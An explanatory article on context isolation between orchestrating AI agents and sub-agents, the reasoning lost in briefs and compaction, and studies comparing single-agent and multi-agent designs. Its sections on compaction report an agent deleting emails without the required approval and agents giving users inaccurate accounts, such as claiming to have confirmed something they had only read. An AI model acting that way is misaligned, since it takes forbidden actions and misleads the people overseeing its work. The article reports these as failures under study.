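# Context isolation between orchestrating AI agents and their sub-agents, and the reasoning lost in handoffs

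## How an orchestrating agent hands work to sub-agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request, for instance to search the web, open a file or run a program. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the model's input. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the loop repeats until it writes an answer instead. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work like this, as do research assistants that search the web for many minutes before they answer.

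The context is all the text the model can read at a given step: the user's instructions, the model's own earlier reasoning, and the tool calls and results so far. The model has no other information except what it learned in training, so text that never entered the context cannot influence the next step. Developers measure context in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once.

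A long task can fill the context window. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), the model's responses can get worse well before that point as irrelevant material builds up. One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the context with a summary so that work can continue. An agent that does all the work in sequence in one continuous context, with or without compaction, is a single-threaded agent. Another remedy is to divide the task among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work, hands parts of it to sub-agents and combines what they return.

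*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project that had to be split among several agents. The physicists wanted a theorem about quantum states, with its full proof, in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify, and the library around it grew to about 227,000 lines of code. No single agent session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing library, the state of the proof and the theorem the physicists wanted, so an orchestrator gave bounded tasks to specialised sub-agents.

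Each sub-agent usually works in its own context. Under context isolation, the orchestrator and sub-agent cannot read each other's context and share only what they send each other. The orchestrator sends a brief describing the sub-agent's part of the task, and the sub-agent sends back a report when it finishes. Each transfer of work between contexts is a handoff. The sub-agent's trace, the full sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results, stays in its own context.

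Much of this loss is intended. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to check an order while diagnosing a technical fault. Reading the order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context. If a sub-agent reads it instead, the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs, such as the order's status and date.

### One delegation, step by step

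*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the cycle in a compact notation. SearchSwarm is a system for long web-research tasks, which the researchers also used to experiment with training a model to delegate.

An agent at work on a question $q$ produces three things at each step $t$. The thought $\tau_t$ is the model's reasoning about what it has found and what to do next. The action $a_t$ is a tool call, and the observation $o_t$ is whatever the tool returns. The history $H_{t-1}$ holds all the thoughts, actions and observations before step $t$. The model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution $\pi$, which depends on the question and the history:

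$$\tau_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, H_{t-1})$$

Delegation is one more tool call in this scheme, and it runs as follows.

1. The orchestrator reasons over its history. The thought $\tau_t$ may be long: it can go back to what the user asked for, compare ways of dividing the work and drop some of them.
2. The orchestrator writes a brief $b$ and calls the delegation tool with it, so that $a_t$ is `call_sub_agent(b)`.
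3. The harness opens a fresh context that contains the brief. There the sub-agent runs a loop of its own and produces a sub-trajectory:

$$H^{sub} = (b, (\tau^s_0, a^s_0, o^s_0), \dots, (\tau^s_S, a^s_S, o^s_S), r)$$

4. The harness passes the report $r$ to the orchestrator as the result of the tool call: $o_t = r$.

The superscript $s$ marks the sub-agent's own thoughts, actions and observations, and the capital $S$ is the number of its last step. The brief has the same place in the sub-agent's record that the user's question has in the orchestrator's. Because the sub-agent's steps depend on $b$ alone, two orchestrators with different histories that wrote the same brief would get sub-agents that behave alike, apart from random variation. A constraint that the user mentioned an hour earlier affects the sub-agent's work only if the orchestrator puts it in the brief.

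The equation $o_t = r$ means that the orchestrator receives the sub-agent's report as an observation, like a page of search hits or any other tool result. The orchestrator's next step depends on a history that now ends with the report and contains none of the sub-agent's thoughts or observations. In SearchSwarm, the orchestrator has a context window of 128,000 tokens and each sub-agent has one of 64,000. A sub-agent can therefore fill a window half the size of the orchestrator's while adding only the call and the report to the orchestrator's context.

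Lan and colleagues regard this as a single agent managing its own context, since the same model acts as both orchestrator and sub-agent and writes both the brief and the report. On that view, a handoff closely resembles compaction, which condenses work the agent has already done. But the writer of a brief also has to guess what the sub-agent will need.

Coding agents are a little less isolated from each other, because the orchestrator and sub-agent often work on the same files. The sub-agent can read code that the brief does not mention, and the orchestrator can open a file that the sub-agent has changed. But these files usually contain the result of a decision without the reasons for it.

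### An invented example: the failing payment test

In this invented example, an orchestrator is reworking an online shop's checkout, and its context has reached 45,000 tokens. Early in the conversation, the user wrote that the shop had charged some customers twice last month. Now a test that simulates a purchase fails because the expected confirmation never arrives. In a 150-token brief, the orchestrator names the test and tells a sub-agent to fix the failure, then run the full test suite. It leaves out the double charges, which seemed unrelated.

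The sub-agent reads 60,000 tokens of code, logs and test output. It first suspects that the shop's credentials with the payment provider have expired, but they work when it tries them. It then suspects a rounding error in the currency conversion, but when it prints the amounts, they agree to the cent. Finally, it finds that the simulated provider answers the first request after the shop's code has stopped waiting. It changes the code to resend the payment request when no answer comes, up to a total of three attempts, and the test passes. The sub-agent returns a 300-token report, in which it states that the cause was a timeout, that the payment module now copes with slow answers, and that the whole test suite passes.

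Sending the request again is an implicit decision, a choice made through an action but never stated. It is risky here because the provider may have already taken the money and only responded late. If so, the second request would charge the customer twice, because the sub-agent did not give both requests an identifier that would let the provider recognise the repeat.

To say that an agent knows something means, in what follows, only that its context contains it. The orchestrator now knows:

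- that the test failed because of a timeout, on the sub-agent's account;
- that the payment module has changed;
- that all the tests pass.

It does not know:

- that the sub-agent suspected the credentials and the rounding, or on what evidence it ruled them out;
- that the shop's code now repeats payment requests, how often, and without an identifier;
- whether the sub-agent considered anything else, such as simply waiting longer for the first answer;
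- what the other material in those 60,000 tokens contained, including anything that bears on the rest of the checkout.

The sub-agent never learned of the double charges. The user's complaint is in the orchestrator's context and the decision to repeat payments is in the sub-agent's, so neither agent can see both. But delegating the work did keep the orchestrator's context smaller. It grew by 450 tokens, to 45,450, and would have passed 105,000 if the orchestrator had done the work itself.

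The orchestrator could still discover the repeated requests by opening the changed file. The rejected explanations are harder to recover. They are part of the rationale, meaning the reasons for a choice and the options the agent tried or rejected, and here the rationale exists only in the sub-agent's trace. An agent that later suspects the credentials will have to test them again.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

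Products differ in how much of the orchestrator's context a new sub-agent receives. In late November 2026 an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent started with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, that context contains:

- a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) of the sub-agent's own, with details such as the working directory;
- the brief, which Claude writes when it delegates;
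- the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep instructions that apply to every session;
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository;
- the full text of any "skills", or prepared instructions, that the sub-agent's definition names.

A sub-agent starts without the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has already read. Two built-in sub-agents, one for exploring code and one for planning, also start without the CLAUDE.md files and the snapshot. In the payment example, a warning about double charges would have reached an ordinary sub-agent if the user had written it into CLAUDE.md, but not if the user had only mentioned it in conversation.

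Anthropic tells developers who build on the same machinery that a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can send a finished sub-agent another message, and the sub-agent resumes with its full history, which Claude Code keeps in a separate file. But if the final message omits a decision, the orchestrator has no reason to ask about it.

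The main exception to the fresh start is a forked context, a copy of the orchestrator's whole context that another agent receives instead of a brief. Claude Code can start a fork on its own, under a setting that has been on by default since version 2.1.302, and a user can start one with a command. The fork has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as the original conversation. Anthropic recommends forks when any other sub-agent would need too much background, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point. A fork prevents loss only when the orchestrator hands work to the sub-agent, because the parent conversation still receives just the final result and none of the fork's tool calls. In the payment example, a fork would have had the complaint about double charges in its context and might have handled the timeout differently, but the orchestrator would still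 have received 300 tokens.

The evidence is weaker for Codex. OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026 version) covers permissions and settings. A sub-agent inherits the limits on what it may do to the computer, and any model or tool settings that its definition leaves out. How much conversation it inherits depends on a parameter called `fork_turns`. The orchestrator can set this parameter in OpenAI's API, where the multi-agent mode was still in beta in November 2026, and OpenAI's guide includes an example that sets it to "all". *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three options for Codex: the full history, the last few turns, or a clean start. Vaughan writes that Codex copies the full history if the orchestrator leaves the parameter out.

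In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, Codex users came to the same conclusion from the program's source code. One of them added that the copy drops the orchestrator's reasoning and its records of tool calls. These are users' accounts, and OpenAI may have changed the default since. If they are right, Codex's default is the opposite of Claude Code's, but a full-history fork would still give the sub-agent the conversation without the reasoning behind the orchestrator's brief.

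Copying the history may increase usage. The user who opened the forum discussion compared two machines with the same set-up, one where 360 sub-agents branched off a long conversation and one where 352 sub-agents ran in a new session. Usage was 2.6 times as high on the first machine. The user attributed this to the copied history, but an informal comparison of two people's work cannot rule out other causes. A full-history fork also keeps the orchestrator's agent type, model and reasoning effort, according to a Codex message that Vaughan quotes. He therefore advises a clean start for a sub-agent with a special role, such as a security reviewer.

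Sub-agents can sometimes delegate to sub-agents of their own, which adds handoffs. SearchSwarm permits one level of sub-agents, Claude Code allows three by default, and OpenAI's programming interface sets no fixed limit. A discovery at the third level has to be included in three successive reports to reach the orchestrator. If a sub-agent finds a security flaw that matters to the work of another on the same level, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and warns that critical details are often lost or summarised away over several such handoffs.

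### The two questions in dispute

Developers and researchers disagree about how much harm this arrangement does because they answer two questions differently. The first is whether decisions made in separate contexts fit together. Suppose a second sub-agent in the invented example is working on the shop's order page at the same time, and makes the page resubmit the payment once if no confirmation appears. Each change is sensible by itself and passes its own tests, but together they can send one customer's payment request six times, in two submissions of three attempts each.

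The second question is whether a human or agent can recover the reasons for a decision after it has caused trouble. When someone discovers the duplicate charges, the orchestrator's context contains 300 tokens about a timeout. The decision to repeat the request, and any reasoning that led to it, are in a trace that the orchestrator never read.

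## The case for keeping one continuous context

An agent that plans and carries out all its work in one context never writes a brief, so no detail can be lost in a handoff. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a general argument on this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025). Yan starts with the common design of an orchestrator with parallel sub-agents, repairs it step by step, and arrives at a single agent.

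### From parallel sub-agents to a single thread

Yan's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the request between two sub-agents, and each receives only its own subtask. The first is asked to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the invisible outlines a game uses to detect collisions. It misunderstands and builds a background like that of Super Mario Bros., which also has green pipes. The second is asked to build a bird that the player can move up and down. Its bird does not look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. Another agent then has to combine two pieces that do not match.

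Copying the original request into both briefs would probably be enough here, since both sub-agents would then read the words "Flappy Bird". But Yan objects that real requests rarely fit in one message. The user and the agent have usually exchanged several messages, the agent has called tools to decide how to divide the task, and any detail in that history could change what a subtask means. Yan therefore proposes a first principle: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages".

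In the third design, each sub-agent receives the full traces of the agents that worked before it, so both have the information about which game they are building. But they work at the same time, without access to each other's work, so the bird and the background may have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". A sub-agent that draws a bird has to choose its colours and outline, whether or not it reports those choices.

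Yan would by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is a single-threaded agent, because the context for each action includes all the earlier ones. Yan thinks developers can get very far with this design, but on a very large task the history outgrows the context window. The fifth design therefore adds a separate model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Yan warns that this is hard to get right because it requires working out which information will matter later. Cognition fine-tuned a smaller model to do this.

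The Flappy Bird example has two separate faults. One sub-agent made a Super Mario background because it misread its brief. The name of the game was in the orchestrator's context, so passing on more of that context would have prevented the mistake. The styles clashed because the sub-agents chose them at the same time. Sharing traces cannot prevent this kind of clash, because neither choice is in a trace yet when the other is made.

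To avoid those conflicts, the sub-agents have to take turns. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, jxnl.co's interview with Yan, describes an arrangement in which the second sub-agent starts after the first has finished and sees everything the first one did. The two sub-agents then differ little from a single agent that works through the subtasks in order, and the developer has given up the speed of parallel work.

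A plan might achieve some of the same effect. Yan attributes the clash of styles to assumptions nobody had prescribed in advance. An orchestrator could prescribe them, for instance by putting a colour palette and a pixel size in both briefs. In the interview, Yan treats planning as a way to manage context for much the same reason. But a plan covers only the choices someone thought of. Researchers later used coding experiments to study how much damage the remaining choices do.

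The Flappy Bird example is an illustration, not an experiment. Yan does not report building the game under any of the five designs or counting how often sub-agents clashed, and concedes that the example may seem contrived. It shows that these failures are possible and have different causes, but not how common they are or how often a single agent would have made a bad game by itself.

### Edit apply models and question-answering sub-agents

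Yan also draws on two cases from working products, one of which is the "edit apply" model. In 2024, many large models were bad at producing code edits in the strict format that software needs to apply them. Developers of coding tools, including Cognition, instead had the large model describe the change in prose and a small model rewrite the whole file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit when the description was even slightly ambiguous. By June 2025, Yan writes, a single model more often decided on an edit and made it in one action.

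This small handoff is telling because the large model had already made the decision and only had to describe it. It is less clean as evidence about context, because the model that applied the edits was also the weaker of the two. Yan gives no error rates, and some of the mistakes may have come from that model's lack of ability rather than from what the description left out, so it might have made them even with the full trace.

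Yan accepts the other case. As of June 2025, Claude Code used sub-agents but never worked in parallel with them, and it usually had them answer questions rather than write code. Yan thought this design was deliberately simple. A sub-agent can answer a well-defined question without the main agent's context, and its searching stays out of the main agent's history. OpenCode, another coding agent, also restricted its sub-agents to reading, according to the interview. Two sub-agents that only read can still return conflicting answers, and the main agent then has to choose between them without having seen what either was based on.

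Yan considered letting parallel agents talk through their differences, as two engineers do when their changes conflict, but agents in 2025 could not do this much more reliably than a single agent could do the work. To brief a colleague well, an engineer keeps track of what the colleague already knows, and Yan thought models were still poor at that. Yan expected the skill to develop as single agents were made better at communicating with people, so the advice was somewhat provisional. Ten months later, Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) upheld the warning for agents that write in parallel but endorsed some narrower arrangements.

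### Compaction as a handoff

The fifth design is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Soon after reading Yan's essay, Kellogg pointed out in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that a model which shortens the history and passes it on is one more agent. The objection holds even when the same model writes the summary and continues from it, because the summary then serves as a brief.

OpenAI's prompts for Codex describe compaction as a handoff to another model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the prompts. The main instruction reads: "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task." Codex then presents the summary to the continuing model as the work of "another language model".

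No summariser can be sure of avoiding loss, for a reason that *KVMem* (2026) sets out. Let $H$ be the full history and $C(H)$ the shorter text that replaces it. Because $C$ discards information, two different histories can produce the same text:

$$H_1 \neq H_2, \qquad C(H_1) = C(H_2)$$

Suppose the user mentioned double charges in $H_1$ but not in $H_2$, and the summary omits them in both cases. An agent that later has to decide whether to repeat a payment request reads the same summary either way, so it has no basis for acting differently. A longer summary makes such omissions less likely but takes up more of the context window. Like the writer of a brief, the summariser has to guess what later steps will need.

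Most coding sessions end before their context is compacted. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* inferred compactions from sudden, lasting drops in context length and found at least one in 8.8% of 8,058 sessions. The share was 4.4% for Claude and 17.4% for Codex. Sessions with any compactions averaged 3.5, and a few Codex sessions had dozens. The objection therefore doesn't apply to about nine-tenths of sessions, although developers are most tempted to split the long tasks where it does.

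Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, measured the harm one such handoff can do. They used a recorded session with Pi, an open-source coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a single graphics card. The user, played by another model, complained that text copied from Pi's window with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces, and asked for an extension to fix it. The agent read through Pi's code and decided, in its reasoning, to intercept Pi's own copy function. Its context filled up before it had written any of the extension. After compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was no way to intercept the copy.

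Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before that compaction and restarted it many times with different compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary. The add-on pi-vcc makes a short digest by fixed rules, without a model. Woolford's method keeps all the agent's messages to the user word for word, cuts tool results and reasoning, and lets the agent look up what was cut. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent intercepted the copy function as it had planned.

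| Model | Treatment of the old context | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Woolford's method | 24 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Woolford's method, without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 |

Pi's default summariser does not see the agent's reasoning, and the agent had stated its decision nowhere else. With Qwen, 26 of the 35 summaries contained a flat statement that an extension could not do the job, although the agent had concluded that it could. Agents then treated this claim as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had only read in the summary. Several others rejected the claim after a few dozen more steps, so a bad summary did not determine the outcome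 by itself.

In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent raised the same doubts about intercepting the copy function, but its context still contained the reasoning that had resolved them, and it kept to the plan every time. Compaction had removed part of that reasoning. An agent could easily rediscover the doubts from Pi's code, but it was harder to rediscover why it had dismissed them.

Woolford and Suzuki picked this single case because the agent had gone wrong, so 13 in 35 can't be used to estimate how often compaction does harm in general. Some of the workarounds were also reasonable designs. The count shows only that the agent often abandoned a settled plan, and that it never did so when it could still read its own history.

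### How much a single thread can recover

Even a single thread that forgets has an advantage over parallel sub-agents because it makes its decisions one at a time. It may contradict an earlier decision, but by then the earlier work is often in a file, where the agent can notice the conflict. When two sub-agents decide at the same moment, neither has yet produced work that the other could check.

Compaction can do little damage to benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made agents compact at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens while they replicated research papers and rebuilt existing programs. At the lowest threshold, the OpenAI models compacted between 15 and 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex's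 score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the nature of the tasks. The goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is on disk, so an agent that has lost its history can reread its own files.

A user's instructions are often not saved in any file. The same researchers checked whether 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction, and 81% did. The summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the payment example, a single-threaded agent that compacted before it reached the failing test might have lacked the information about the double charges, just as the sub-agent did.

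In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. Across their wider tests, only 17% of constraints survived. This is far fewer than Salle and colleagues found, but Wang and colleagues had planted the constraints in long transcripts and tested mainly open-weight models and cruder methods. They also found a remedy that takes little compute. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and keeps a list of standing constraints. When the harness attached this list to the summary, more than 90% of constraints survived.

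Repeated compaction makes matters worse, because each new summary starts from the last one. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules against cheating, and about two were gone by the tenth compaction. Amp's *Handoff (No More Compaction)* gives this stacking of summaries as one reason for removing compaction from the coding agent Amp. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by discarding the previous summary and always going back to the original material. This cut costs by up to half on a set of command-line tasks, with no loss of performance.

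Developers can also train the agent that does the compacting. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the company Cursor made summary-writing part of its coding model's training. *AutoCompact* (2026) reports higher success rates on two coding benchmarks after training a model to choose when to compact and what to keep. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, its success rate fell, so the benefit did not come from extra coding practice alone.

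Cognition's experience supports Yan's warning that all this takes work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write notes to itself unprompted, and Cognition tried relying on them in place of its own compaction system. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse. The alternative is a window large enough that the harness never has to compact, but the uncompacted runs in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment read about twice as many tokens as the others.

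Sub-agents also delay compaction. In *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*, Ethayarajh (2026) recommends them for this reason, but adds that every report is a partial view, which leaves the user with "a hierarchy of compactions". Salle and colleagues did not compare the best compaction method with parallel sub-agents in the same harness, leaving that to future work.

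## The case for sub-agents with separate contexts

In the same week as Yan's essay, Anthropic published a case for the design Yan warned against. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes Research, a Claude feature that answers broad questions by searching the web and the user's documents. One agent plans the search, and several sub-agents carry it out in parallel.

Anthropic's argument starts from the idea that search is compression, because a researcher reads a great deal and keeps very little. If a single agent does all the reading, the useless pages stay in its context with the useful ones. A sub-agent can read the pages in its own context and return only its findings. Several sub-agents can therefore read more in total than one context window could hold.

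Separate contexts also make a search less dependent on the first path taken. An agent's next step depends on its whole history, so an early guess about where the answer lies can influence every later query. Yan values this continuity because it keeps decisions consistent, but in open-ended research it can also keep an agent on a poor line of enquiry. A sub-agent with a fresh context inherits only the guesses that the orchestrator includes in its brief.

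### How the Research system works

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, thinks through the question and saves its plan outside its context, because the harness truncates the context above 200,000 tokens and could lose the plan. It then briefs three to five sub-agents, which run at the same time. Each one searches, assesses the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent searches the documents and the finished text for the passage that supports each claim.

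After the lead agent writes from its sub-agents' findings, the citation agent links the claims back to the original documents. It can restore these links because the documents still exist outside any agent's context. But a sub-agent's reasons for trusting one page over another exist only in its own context, so the citation agent can't recover them.

In the June 2025 version, the lead agent waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish. It could not redirect them midway, they could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Early versions also misjudged how much effort a question needed, sometimes starting 50 sub-agents for a simple one. Anthropic added guidelines to the prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. It also wrote rules for briefs, because vague briefs had led sub-agents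 to repeat each other's searches.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic compared a single agent running Claude Opus 4 with a multi-agent system, in which a lead agent ran Opus 4 and its sub-agents ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so it could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. The gain can't come from stronger models, since the sub-agents ran on the weaker of the two.

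One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed. This question suits the multi-agent design unusually well because looking up one company's board requires no knowledge of another's. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, by contrast, the bird and the background had to match.

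On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because of the number of tokens they can use on a problem. On this account, separate contexts are primarily a way to use more tokens than one context window allows.

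In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. A multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In January 2026, Anthropic put that ratio at three to ten for equivalent tasks.

The 90.2% comparison therefore does not show whether the sub-agents helped because their contexts were separate or because they did more work. A fair test would give the single agent as many tokens as the whole team.

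Anthropic's claims about speed also call for caution. In June 2025, it reported that running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions, compared with its earlier, sequential searches. By January 2026, it was telling developers that multi-agent systems often take longer than single agents because they do much more work, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

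In the June 2025 article, Anthropic advised against using the design where all the agents need the same context or where their tasks depend heavily on each other. It largely agreed with Yan about coding, giving most coding tasks as an example of a poor fit because they have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel. Anthropic added that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

### Context protection

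Developers can also use a single sub-agent just to keep clutter out of the main agent's context, which Anthropic calls context protection. Its example is the customer-support agent from earlier, which gets an order's status and date from a sub-agent instead of reading the whole order history. Anthropic thinks this works best under three conditions:

- the subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task;
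- the subtask is well defined, with clear criteria for what to extract;
- the subtask is a lookup or retrieval whose results need filtering before use.

The second condition is the hardest to meet because the sub-agent has to know what is relevant to a problem it has not seen. If the customer's fault came from combining the new product with one bought last year, a summary of the order's status and date would leave out the vital fact. The invented payment test from earlier meets the first condition, with 60,000 tokens of code and logs, but fails the other two because the sub-agent was making changes and nobody had told it which of them to report.

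Anthropic also advises dividing work by the context each part needs, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasoning behind its choices. In one experiment, Anthropic gave planning, implementation, testing and review to separate agents, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. By then, its general advice was to start with a single agent, because it had seen teams spend months building elaborate systems and then find that better prompts for one agent achieved the same results.

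### How long contexts affect answers

Keeping clutter out of a context is useful only if the clutter does harm. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews several studies that found it does. Of the 13 models that Modarressi and colleagues tested, 11 scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short context. Hong and colleagues found declines in 18 commercial models, though the size of the decline varied with the task. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even when the model had located the relevant passage. Newer models may be less affected, and the size of the effect has to be measured for each one.

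In a small test of their own, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, 100 arithmetic problems, each preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. An instruction at the top asked the model to put its answer on a separate line in a set format. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length, but the share of responses without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was still correct in 47 of the 51 responses that lacked the line at the longest length.

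The model could still do the arithmetic but often failed to follow an instruction from far back in its context. Compaction has a similar weakness. The summaries that Salle and colleagues tested lost instructions about how to work far more often than requirements about what to build. A sub-agent's brief can help by restating such an instruction next to the work. A reminder in a single agent's context can also help, and Anchan and Sen expect repeating the format request beside the question to reduce the failures.

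### Single and multiple agents with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to separate the effect of the design from that of the extra tokens. They first give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that $M$ cannot contain more information about $Y$ than $C$ does:

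$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

An agent that has $C$ could always write $M$ itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so the lowest achievable error rate with $C$ is no higher than with $M$.

This result applies to an ideal reader that uses everything in its context, and real models don't. In a search task, $C$ also has to include every page any sub-agent read, which may not fit in one context window. Tran and Kiela accept that real models use context imperfectly, and predict that multiple agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly.

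The experiment used multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, from two public datasets. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which count intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget, while the multi-agent systems divided it among their workers. This table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the models and datasets.

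| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Workers solve successive steps | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Workers solve separate subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Workers take different roles on the whole question | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Two workers debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Workers answer independently and a judge chooses | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

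With a budget of only 100 thinking tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average score, often without using its full budget. On one dataset, with Qwen3 and the largest budget, it used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens, while the design with a judge used 5,571 and got the same score. Particular models were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, debate often did better than the single agent on the harder dataset.

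At 10,000 tokens, the designs that gave every worker the whole question scored within a percentage point of the single agent. The two that split the question were about three and four points behind it. The prompts in those two designs still included the original question, and workers on successive steps also saw the full plan and the earlier workers' outputs. They did not see the reasoning behind those outputs, so this is a fairly direct test of what a handoff leaves out. However, the workers also had to share the token budget, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of smaller budgets from that of the missing reasoning.

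An analysis of errors also suggests that handoffs caused some of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the successive workers were right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in the final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72, so an agent can also drop a correct answer without a handoff.

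Tran and Kiela then damaged the reasoning text before the model answered. The successive workers overtook the single agent when 70% of the text was replaced with random tokens or mask symbols, but the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. Random corruption only roughly resembles what happens in a long session, and the added sentences were a much milder test than tens of thousands of tokens of old logs. None of the systems used tools, so the results do not apply directly to agents that search the web.

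### Results by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues did use agents with tools in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for the last two. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

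The researchers compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. In the first, an orchestrator directed three sub-agents over up to five rounds. In the second, three agents worked without communicating, and the system simply joined their outputs. The other two let agents message each other directly, one with an orchestrator and one without. The table shows how the average scores of the first two arrangements differed from the single agent's.

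| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent's score | Change with orchestrator and sub-agents | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
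| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The traces help explain the extremes. In Finance Agent, one sub-agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the item. The orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although at most the crafting needed a separate agent.

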